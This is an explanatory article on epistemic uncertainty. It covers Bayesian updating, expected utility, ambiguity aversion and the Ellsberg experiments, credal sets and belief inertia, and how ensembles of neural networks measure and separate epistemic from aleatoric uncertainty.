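# Epistemic uncertainty: how it is measured and how it should affect decisions

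## What is epistemic uncertainty, and when does it matter for a choice?

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from an agent's lack of knowledge. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and engineers contrast it with uncertainty that comes from chance. They study it because people, institutions and machines usually have to act before they know everything relevant. There is a long-running dispute over whether an agent that knows more, or expects to know more soon, should act more boldly or more cautiously.

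Suppose an agent has tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads, and has never tossed a second coin. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of either coin, yet it knows far more about the first. A coin's bias is its long-run proportion of heads. If the agent began by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it can now be 95% sure that the first coin's bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. For the second coin, the 95% range is 0.025 to 0.975. The 1/2 is the agent's predictive probability, the probability it gives an outcome after averaging over everything it is unsure of, which hides the difference in what it knows about the two coins.

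### Chance and missing knowledge

The agent's uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic, and more tosses would reduce it. Its uncertainty about how a coin of known bias will land is aleatoric. Even if it knew the coin was fair, it could do no better than give heads a probability of 1/2.

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on how the agent describes the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew the full physical state of a spinning coin could predict its landing better than chance. Uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would then count as epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give engineers a pragmatic version, in which uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model,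 and aleatoric otherwise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that machine-learning researchers use the terms in several conflicting ways, but the distinction is clear enough for a coin with a fixed, unknown bias.

Economists draw a different distinction. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty, where the agent knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for everything else, mostly situations too unusual to belong to such a group. Later writers usually call this second category ambiguity. *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences* (Camerer and Weber, 1992), a survey of the field, defines it as uncertainty about probability that results from "missing information that is relevant and could be known".

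A bet on the tested coin is very nearly a case of risk, and a bet on the untested coin is a case of ambiguity. But the distinction between risk and ambiguity can differ from the one between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, because the first concerns whether the agent has definite probabilities and the second concerns the source of the uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) gives the example of a program that prints the 10,000th binary digit of pi. The output is not random, so the uncertainty is wholly epistemic. An agent that has not done the calculation may still assign a probability of exactly 1/2 to the digit being 1 and bet as it would on a fair coin.

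### Learning and its limits

The standard method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence is Bayes's rule. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the agent's probability for the hypothesis before the data arrive, and P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | D), is the posterior. For example, a coin might land heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at first. The probability of heads on the first toss is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If that toss comes up heads, the posterior for the 80% hypothesis is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the predictive probability of another head rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

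The rule shows how the two original coins differ, even though both have a predictive probability of 1/2. One more head would raise that probability to 0.5005 for the tested coin and to 0.667 for the untested one.

An agent may be uncertain because it lacks data, the ability to calculate, or awareness of a possibility. In a passage that Fowlie quotes, the statistician Bruno de Finetti described the first two. He observed that people may fail to foresee an outcome because they cannot obtain precise data, or because they cannot carry out the calculation even though they know the laws. Uncertainty about a digit of pi is of the second kind. An agent lacks awareness when, for example, it bets on a coin without considering that the other party might refuse to pay. Knight allowed for such cases with a category for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly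 counts as an error of judgment.

The phrase "bounded knowledge" covers limits on data, computation and awareness. Bayes's rule directly addresses only the limits on data. To apply it, an agent must be able to work out P(D | H), the probability of the data given a hypothesis, and must already have listed the hypotheses to which it assigns probabilities.

### From beliefs to choices

Decision theorists describe a choice by its acts, which are the options open to the agent, its states, which are the ways the world might be, and the consequence of each act in each state. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values a consequence. The expected utility of an act is

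EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state),

with the sum running over all the states. Expected utility theory recommends the act for which this number is highest. Schmeidler and Wakker, in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, note that the usual attribution is to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates expected utility theory with a cook deciding whether to add an egg that may be rotten to an omelette. Suppose a large omelette has a utility of 10, a small one 8 and a ruined one 0. If the egg is fresh with probability 0.9, adding it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than the certain 8 from leaving it out. If the probability that the egg is fresh is below 0.8, the cook should leave it out.

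Expected utility theory represents risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, then $100 has a utility of 10 and $25 has a utility of 5. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the agent values it at $25, although it pays $50 on average.

### The baseline: only the predictive probability counts

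Now suppose this agent can take a single bet that pays $100 if one of the coins lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the coin's bias were θ, the expected utility would be θ × 10 + (1 − θ) × 0 = 10θ. The agent does not know θ, so it averages 10θ over its posterior, which gives ten times the average value of θ. That average value is the predictive probability of heads, which is 1/2 for both coins. Both bets therefore have an expected utility of 5 regardless of how spread out the agent's beliefs about θ are, and the agent should be willing to exchange either bet for $25.

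An agent can therefore learn a lot about a coin without changing the value of a bet on it. If the agent tosses the untested coin 1,000 times and gets 500 heads, a bet on the next toss is still worth $25. The tosses don't change the bet's value for a risk-averse agent either, because a concave utility function penalises a spread of payoffs, and both coins have the same spread, an even chance of $100 or nothing.

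The result depends on expected utility being linear in probabilities. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove more generally that averaging an act's expected value over the candidate probability models gives the same answer as calculating it once under the averaged model. They also show that this equivalence generally fails for other ways of scoring a gamble, such as expected shortfall, the average result over a fixed share of the worst cases. Banking regulators use expected shortfall as a standard measure of market risk.

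Suppose a bet pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and we score it by its average payoff in the worst half of cases. If the coin is known to be fair, the worst half is all tails, so the bet scores $0. Now suppose the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The bet scores $100 if the coin has two heads and $0 if it has two tails, for an average of $50. Averaging the scores this way makes the bet look better when we know less about the coin, which is the opposite of what an ambiguity-averse agent would want.

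Knight accepted something close to the baseline, although economists associate him with the view that unmeasurable uncertainty is special. He wrote that when only one instance is at issue, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and ...". He added that sensible people hardly ever see a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when their life or entire fortune is at stake.

Other writers reject the baseline even for single bets. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, hold that two situations can have the same probabilities and utilities and still call for different decisions. Camerer and Weber describe a coin that someone has flipped thousands of times and found to be fair, and another that someone has flipped only twice, getting one head and one tail. Many people think both coins are probably fair but still prefer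 to bet on the first, as if they agreed with Gärdenfors and Sahlin. This is evidence about how people choose, and a defender of expected utility can reply that they are making a mistake.

### What breaks the baseline

Even for an agent that fully accepts expected utility, the baseline covers only a single choice with no chance to learn. The simplest case it leaves out is repetition. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin known to be fair with the trick coin. The forecasts are identical for one toss but differ for two, because the probability of two heads is 1/4 with the fair coin and 1/2 with the trick coin. If each head pays $100 and the agent's utility is the square root of its total winnings, its options over two tosses compare as follows.

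| Plan | No heads | One head | Two heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin twice | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 8.54 |
| Trick coin twice, with no switching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 7.07 |
| Trick coin first, then the fair coin if it lands tails | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9.57 |

A risk-averse agent should choose the coin it knows if it must commit in advance, but start with the coin it doesn't know if it can switch after the first toss. The effect also appears outside toy examples. Osband and colleagues tested seven methods of training neural networks on simulated classification problems. The methods were almost equally good at predicting one outcome at a time but differed widely at predicting ten together. Success in a repeated-choice task correlated with the quality of the joint predictions, but not significantly with that of the single ones.

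The table also shows why irreversible acts matter. Being locked into the trick coin lowers the agent's expected utility by 2.5 units compared with being free to switch, while being locked into the fair coin makes no difference when there is no other coin to learn about. An irreversible act is therefore a special problem only when useful information might arrive afterwards. Otherwise, the baseline applies to permanent acts too.

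An agent can also depart from the baseline by replacing expected utility with a rule that is sensitive to ambiguity. Suppose the agent will say only that the untested coin's probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and it ranks each bet by its lowest expected utility over that range. The $100 bet on heads then scores 3, which is worth the same as $9, while a bet on a coin known to be fair still scores 5. A bet on tails with the untested coin also scores 3, so the agent prefers the known coin whichever side it bets on. Many people show the same preference with the urns in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, takes evidence of this kind as a reason to modify the standard criterion, which treats uncertainty about models as ordinary risk.

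Abstaining from a bet in return for a fixed payment is just another act, and an expected-utility maximiser would accept $30 to give up its bet on either coin. The difference between the coins matters when abstaining or deferring leads to more knowledge, either because the agent gains time to investigate or because someone better informed takes over. Suppose the agent lets a friend who has inspected the coin choose heads or tails. The friend would always win with the trick coin, raising the expected utility from 5 to 10, but could do no better than the agent with a fair coin.

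### What "cautious" and "less uncertain" can mean

These cases involve several kinds of caution, and an agent can show one without the others:

- **Preferring safer payoffs.** The agent takes $25 over an even chance of $100, however well it knows the coin.
- **Keeping options open.** The agent pays for the right to switch coins later, which may mean starting with the riskier one.
- **Avoiding the unfamiliar.** The agent insists on the tested coin although the payoffs and predictive probabilities are the same.
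- **Abstaining or deferring.** The agent leaves the choice to somebody else, who may then take a large gamble.

In the two-toss game, an agent that avoids the unfamiliar coin gives up the most valuable use of its freedom to switch, so the second and third kinds of caution lead to opposite first moves. Knowledge can therefore increase one kind of caution without increasing another.

"Reduced uncertainty" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent has learned something or that it expects to. Suppose the agent can bet $100 on either side of a coin and may watch one toss before it chooses. With the untested coin, it should bet on whichever side came up, which raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3 and its expected utility from 5 to 6.67. With the tested coin, the agent has already done most of its learning, so watching one toss raises its expected utility only from 5 to about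 5.005.

An agent that expects to learn still cannot predict which way its opinion will move. After one toss of the untested coin, the agent's probability of heads will be either 2/3 or 1/3, with equal chances, and these average to the 1/2 it started with. But it can foresee that it will choose better after seeing the toss, so it has a reason to wait before choosing when the coin is untested, and little reason to wait when the coin is tested.

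## Can a single probability express how little an agent knows?

An agent can assign heads a probability of 1/2 for both an untested coin and a well-tested one, so that number alone doesn't show how little it knows about the untested coin. Bayesians reply that the agent also has conditional probabilities, such as the probability of heads given that the last toss landed heads, or given seven heads in the last ten tosses. These differ between the coins, so one more head raises the agent's probability of heads a lot for the untested coin but very little for the tested one.

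The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this resistance to new evidence "resiliency", a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A single probability function covering every sequence of tosses can record the agent's ignorance, although a single number cannot. But this does not justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, because an expected-utility maximiser is still indifferent between single bets on the two coins. A rule could favour resilient probabilities, but as the encyclopedia points out, it would depart from orthodox theory as much as the alternatives do.

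### A distribution over the coin's bias

The agent can express its ignorance more directly by assigning probabilities to the coin's possible biases. This is a second-order distribution, because each bias is itself a chance of heads. Beta distributions are a convenient choice, with density at bias θ proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Beta(1,1) makes all biases equally likely, so it represents the agent's beliefs about the untested coin. Each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so after 500 heads and 500 tails the agent has Beta(501,501).

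A Beta(a, b) distribution has mean m = a/(a + b), which is also the predictive probability of heads, and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)). The mean is 1/2 for both coins, but the standard deviation is about 0.289 for the untested coin and 0.016 for the tested one.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, writes the updating rule in a form that separates the agent's starting opinion from its willingness to change it. After h heads in n tosses, the predictive probability of heads is

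(λγ + h) / (λ + n),

where γ is the starting probability of heads and λ is the starting value of a + b. The larger λ is, the more tosses it takes to move the agent. An agent that starts with γ = 1/2 and λ = 2 has the uniform distribution.

For coin tosses, a second-order distribution is another way of writing the agent's existing probability function. De Finetti proved that if an agent considers the order of tosses irrelevant in sequences of any length, its probabilities are the same as if it had averaged over some distribution of the coin's possible biases. The spread of that distribution explains why one coin's probability is more resilient than the other's.

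But the agent still has to choose a distribution, and the uniform one is less neutral than it looks. It gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Which distribution counts as uniform also depends on how the agent describes the problem. Bradley discusses a puzzle by Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If the agent spreads its probability evenly over the side length, the next box has a 1/2 chance of having sides no longer than 1 metre. If it spreads its probability evenly over the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square metres, the chance of the same outcome is 1/4. The agent has no evidence that favours either description.

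Other questions do not suggest a quantity to spread probability over. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga nevertheless opposes replacing single probabilities with sets of probabilities.

### Sets of probabilities

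A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's beliefs. The lowest probability that the set contains for a claim is the claim's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. (If the set has no lowest or highest value, the limits of the range take their place.) To update a credal set P on evidence E, the agent applies Bayes's rule to each member separately:

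P(H | E) = { p(H | E) : p is in P and p(E) > 0 }.

Suppose the agent starts with every Beta distribution that has λ = 2 and a mean between 0.3 and 0.7. After one head, the lowest mean rises from 0.3 to (0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.533, and the highest rises from 0.7 to (1.4 + 1)/3 = 0.8. If the agent had started with the same set for the other coin, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would have brought all the means to almost exactly 1/2.

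| | Untested coin | Tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same after one more head | 0.667 | 0.5005 |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 0.289 | 0.016 |
| Credal range for heads | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4996 to 0.5004 |
| The same after one more head | 0.533 to 0.8 | 0.5001 to 0.5009 |

One motive for using credal sets goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1921, he observed that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it provides "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this an increase in weight. In the table, the credal range narrows as weight increases, but this does not always happen. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent has gained evidence but may still need a wide range.

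A range of probabilities can also be narrow when the agent has hardly any evidence about the coin in front of it. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* repeats an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin from an urn where each coin biased towards heads is matched by another equally biased towards tails. The agent should give heads a probability of exactly 1/2, although it has never seen the coin tossed. Learning can even widen a range, an effect called dilation.

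Another reason not to use a single probability is to avoid false precision. Vallinder describes an urn of 100 marbles about whose colours the agent has no information. If the agent divides the possibilities into black and not black, and treats them as equally likely, the probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2. If the agent instead uses the eleven basic colour words of English, the probability is 1/11. Joyce argues that by adopting any exact number, the agent would commit itself to more than its evidence supports.

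Credal sets also allow an agent to have no preference between two options without considering them equally good. Suppose it compares a $100 bet on the untested coin with a $100 bet on a fair one. The untested coin has the higher expected payoff under some probabilities in the agent's set and the lower under others. If the two bets were equally good, raising the prize on the untested coin to $101 would make that bet better. But its expected payoff would then range from $30.30 to $70.70, against $50 for the fair coin, so neither bet would be better under every probability in the set. *Should you go with your best guess?* makes a similar case for indeterminate beliefs about the distant consequences of people's actions, which may be too uncertain for anyone to say which option is better.

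An agent with a single probability must also be willing to take at least one side of any small bet, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. An agent whose probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7 can decline both sides of a bet at even odds. Defenders of single probabilities answer that a probability of 1/2 is already noncommittal. The encyclopedia replies that an agent with strong evidence that a coin is fair would also have a probability of 1/2, so we can't tell from the number whether an agent is suspending judgement or knows the odds.

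Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a related representation, belief functions, which measure how far the evidence supports each claim. The support for a claim and its negation can add up to less than 1, so an agent might give 0.3 to heads, 0.3 to tails and leave 0.4 uncommitted. Every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains, but the theory has its own rule for combining separate bodies of evidence. Smith (2022) proposes using belief functions instead of credal sets to represent degrees of belief. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review by Kutej and Rass (2026), reports that ordinary probabilities still dominate risk management.

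### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Ellsberg's 1961 paper gives the best-known example of reasonable choices that a single probability seems unable to account for. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of the following bets pays the same prize if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
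| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the bet with known odds each time. If someone with these preferences maximises expected utility, with probabilities r, b and y for the three colours, then preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probabilities can satisfy both conditions. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

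A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can represent a preference for bets with known chances of winning. Suppose every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while blue's probability ranges from 0 to 2/3 and yellow takes up the rest. An agent that compares bets by their lowest probability of winning then prefers a bet on red (I) to a bet on blue (II), by 1/3 to 0. It also prefers a bet on blue or yellow (IV) to a bet on red or yellow (III), by 2/3 to 1/3.

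Katie Steele has pointed out that the explanation works only if the agent's beliefs are themselves indeterminate. The statistician I. J. Good is often read as saying that people have a precise probability function but only imperfect access to it. If that view is right, one member of the set is the agent's real opinion, and no single member justifies both choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the view that beliefs can be indeterminate, arguing that an agent can decline to give a number because it sees clearly that its evidence does not warrant one.

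### How common are Ellsberg's choices?

Slightly more than half of subjects avoid ambiguity in the typical experiment, but results vary widely. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveys 40 studies with two-colour or three-colour urns, in which the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6% and a median of 58.5%. The average was 51.2% in studies that tested for a strict preference, which excluded indifferent people who used the known odds as a tie-breaker.

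Oechssler and Roomets also ran an experiment in which the experimenters could not know the odds. Subjects hammered nails into a board, and balls bouncing off the nails determined how many of an urn's marbles were yellow and how many were blue. In one version, the urn held 9 green marbles and 21 that were yellow or blue. Someone who considered yellow and blue equally likely would expect 10.5 of each, so choosing green meant accepting a 30% chance of winning instead of an expected 35%. About 40% of subjects were ambiguity averse, and roughly 25% preferred the unknown odds.

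Stricter tests tend to find less ambiguity aversion. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (*How much ambiguity aversion?*, 2012) varied the proportion of red cards in a deck to find when subjects became indifferent between red and a colour with unknown odds. They did this for bets on one colour and again for bets on two. Someone who treats the unknown colours as equally likely should switch at 1/3 in both cases. About a third of the observations were as close to this as the test could measure, compared with about 6% if subjects had answered at random. In the last of three versions, 73% of observations would have suggested strong ambiguity aversion from the one-colour bets alone, but many of these subjects did not show the same aversion when betting on two colours. Charness, Karni and Levin (*Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, 2013) let subjects choose which events to bet on and found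 that a large majority were neutral towards ambiguity and few were averse.

Whether people avoid ambiguity also depends on the stakes and the odds. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, assigned more than 500 participants to bets with different payoffs and probabilities. Participants avoided ambiguity when they had about an even chance of winning €20, as in Ellsberg's original setting. When the chance was about one in ten, or when they stood to lose money, they were neutral or preferred the ambiguous bet.

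These experiments cannot settle whether the choices are rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that subjects misapply a heuristic that serves them well elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than those who take them, or can change the odds. A used-car dealer, for example, usually knows more about the car than the buyer. It makes sense to avoid bets that an opponent could rig, but in the experiment nobody can change the urn after the subject chooses. On this account, an agent should be more willing to bet once it learns that nobody could have rigged the odds, even if it learns nothing about the colours.

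Al-Najjar and Weinstein support their account with an experiment by Yoram Halevy on compound lotteries, whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Of the subjects who worked out the overall odds correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. This suggests that many of the choices Ellsberg described involve a mistake about probability, although a person could also have the same considered reason for disliking both two-stage gambles and ambiguous ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that a consistently ambiguity-averse agent may let sunk costs influence its decisions or prefer not to receive information.

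The evidence on suspicion is mixed. Binmore and colleagues shuffled and dealt the cards in front of subjects, and think this may help explain why they found so little aversion. But Oechssler and Roomets found about as much aversion with their machine as in a control test where the experimenters could have manipulated the odds. Conscious distrust of the experimenter therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though subjects may still be following a habit learned elsewhere.

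Even if the choices Ellsberg described are mistakes, the argument from false precision remains. Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves accept in *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

### Belief inertia

Joyce holds that a credal set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. For a coin about which the agent knows nothing, this seems to include at least every Beta distribution. But an agent with such a set can never narrow its range of probabilities, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

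Suppose the coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. The uniform distribution's predictive probability of heads becomes 901/1,002, or about 0.90. But the set also contains Beta(1, 99,999), whose predictive probability rises only from 0.00001 to 901/101,000, or about 0.009, and Beta(99,999, 1), which ends at about 0.999. More extreme priors in the set end even closer to 0 and 1, so the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges over everything between 0 and 1.

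Bradley notes in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* that every Beta distribution in the set would converge on the coin's true bias as the tosses continued. But there is no limit to how slowly a member can converge, so however many times the coin is tossed, some members will have barely moved.

The simplest remedy is to limit λ. If the agent includes every starting probability between 0 and 1 but fixes λ at 2, its probabilities after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses range from 900/1,002 to 902/1,002, or about 0.898 to 0.900. The agent starts out almost completely ignorant and still learns quickly. The statistician Peter Walley similarly thought that a completely uninformative set is too trivial to be useful, but that sets close to it can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

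However, the agent's evidence does not determine which λ to use. With λ fixed at 1,000, the same tosses leave a range of 0.45 to 0.95. Bradley considers the speed of learning a matter of "epistemic taste", but anyone who adopted credal sets to avoid going beyond the evidence may find this hard to accept. He also proves that if a coherent credal set is unaffected by every relabelling of the possibilities, it cannot guarantee that the agent's range will eventually narrow. An agent that wants this guarantee must therefore treat some descriptions of the problem as special.

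Another remedy is to discard members that made the evidence extremely improbable. Beta(1, 99,999) gave exactly 900 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, compared with 1/1,001 under the uniform distribution. The evidence therefore gives the agent a reason to drop that member, but doing so abandons the standard updating rule and requires a threshold for what counts as too improbable. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, instead proposes solving the problem with requirements on the set as a whole, not just on its individual members.

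Joyce is willing to accept inertia for the unknown coin. Vallinder replies that it cannot be confined to such cases. Before an agent has any evidence, almost every probability function is compatible with what it knows, so the same argument would leave it unable to learn about nearly anything. He concludes that the choice of a starting set must be largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage credal sets seemed to have over a single subjective probability. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia could make two agents with the same evidence disagree even if they had thought of the same possibilities, only because one thought of a possibility before obtaining the evidence and the other thought of it afterward.

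## How is epistemic uncertainty measured in a statistical model?

An agent can list a coin's possible biases and give each one a probability. But an image classifier may have millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can write out a posterior over all of them. Researchers therefore usually measure its epistemic uncertainty indirectly, by getting several predictions for the same input and seeing how much they differ.

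### Several predictions for one input

In principle, a model's predictions come from a posterior over its parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives its own prediction, as each possible bias does for a coin, and the average of these predictions is the model's predictive probability. Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that the exact posterior is rarely practical to compute, so practitioners approximate it. One approximation fits a bell curve around the best parameters found in training. Another, called dropout, runs the same network many times and switches off some of its units at random each time.

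A deep ensemble is a simpler option. Engineers train several networks for the same task, starting each from different random parameters and shuffling the data differently, and then average their predictions. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares two patients who each consult several doctors. The first patient's doctors all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, while the second patient's doctors make confident diagnoses that contradict each other. Averaging the doctors' opinions could give the same probabilities for both patients, but the second has more reason to look for a better doctor.

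How much an ensemble's members disagree also depends on engineering choices. Some researchers train each member on a different random resample of the data, which increases disagreement, while others train every member on the full dataset. Heiss and colleagues point out that engineers usually make such choices, including the learning rate, without considering how they affect disagreement. So there is no reason to expect the amount of disagreement to be right.

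### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put a number on this uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y).

The result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

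Researchers commonly treat the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. The second part is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is how much observing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about the parameters, on average.

Suppose two members of an ensemble both give an event a probability of 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the total is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is also 1 bit, which leaves no disagreement. If they instead give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average and the total stay the same, but each member has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the remaining 0.531 bits are disagreement. The same calculation works for the coins if each possible bias is treated as a member of the ensemble.

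| Source of the predictions | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, both 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two members, 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Tested coin | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Untested coin, all biases equally likely | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Trick coin, with two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) describes a built-in limitation of the formula. The total cannot exceed a fixed maximum, which is 1 bit when there are two possible outcomes, so if the average entropy reaches that maximum, the disagreement must be zero. A blurred photograph of an unfamiliar animal may be both ambiguous and new to the model, but it cannot get the highest score for both.

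### Conflicting definitions

Researchers disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty should be measured by how much the predictions of the remaining hypotheses differ. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a model with only two hypotheses left, one under which the answer is certainly yes and one under which it is certainly no, as with the trick coin. The model's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if it is measured by the difference between predictions, but almost zero if it is measured by the number of hypotheses left. By the second measure, an agent that considers every bias of the coin possible has the most epistemic uncertainty.

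The two measures therefore rank the trick coin and the untested coin in opposite orders, and both are useful. A single toss tells the agent everything about the trick coin, so its high disagreement score correctly reflects the value of the next observation. The untested coin has a lower disagreement score, but learning its bias takes many tosses.

A third group of researchers measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data. This measure has no fixed value for the two-hypothesis model, because it depends on how much training data lies near the input.

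Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will not remove the resulting errors, so some researchers count them as aleatoric. Others do not, because the modeller could remove them by fitting a curve. Many methods calculate epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so the choice of definition changes both estimates.

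### Do the two estimates measure different things?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) suggests that the entropy formula hardly separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. The study applied the formula to twelve kinds of image classifier and compared how the two estimates ranked images, with a rank correlation of 1 meaning identical order. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images.

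Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images, so they are also unfamiliar to the model. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a separate measure of distance from the training images. The distance measure was the best at detecting distorted images, but was no longer the best when the distortions were stronger than those used to tune it.

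De Jong and colleagues, however, prove in a 2026 version of their paper that a high correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates is not in itself a sign of failure, because accurate estimates must be correlated when the true uncertainties are. They therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly shuffling some of the labels should raise only the aleatoric one.

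For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both tests. It closely followed the accuracy lost by shrinking the dataset, and its correlation with the accuracy lost to wrong labels was only 0.015. The aleatoric estimate failed. Shrinking the dataset should not have affected it, but its correlation with the resulting loss of accuracy was about 0.95 in absolute value.

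The results were much worse when all the members started from the same pretrained network. The two estimates were almost fully conflated, and the epistemic one was small throughout, probably because members with the same starting point make more similar predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues had used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain part of their result. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar problem called epistemic collapse, in which measured epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow. A low epistemic estimate may therefore result from similarity among the members, even when their predictions are unreliable.

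*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty estimates against known answers. It took the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes, so that the uncertainty of an ideal learner could be calculated. The spread of the ideal learner's posterior had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the true aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic and aleatoric estimates from ordinary ensembles of neural networks were slightly less correlated than this, although one tree-based method gave two estimates that were perfectly correlated. The paper concludes that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported, at least under this definition of epistemic uncertainty. Its experiments involved predicting quantities, whereas the earlier benchmark involved classification.

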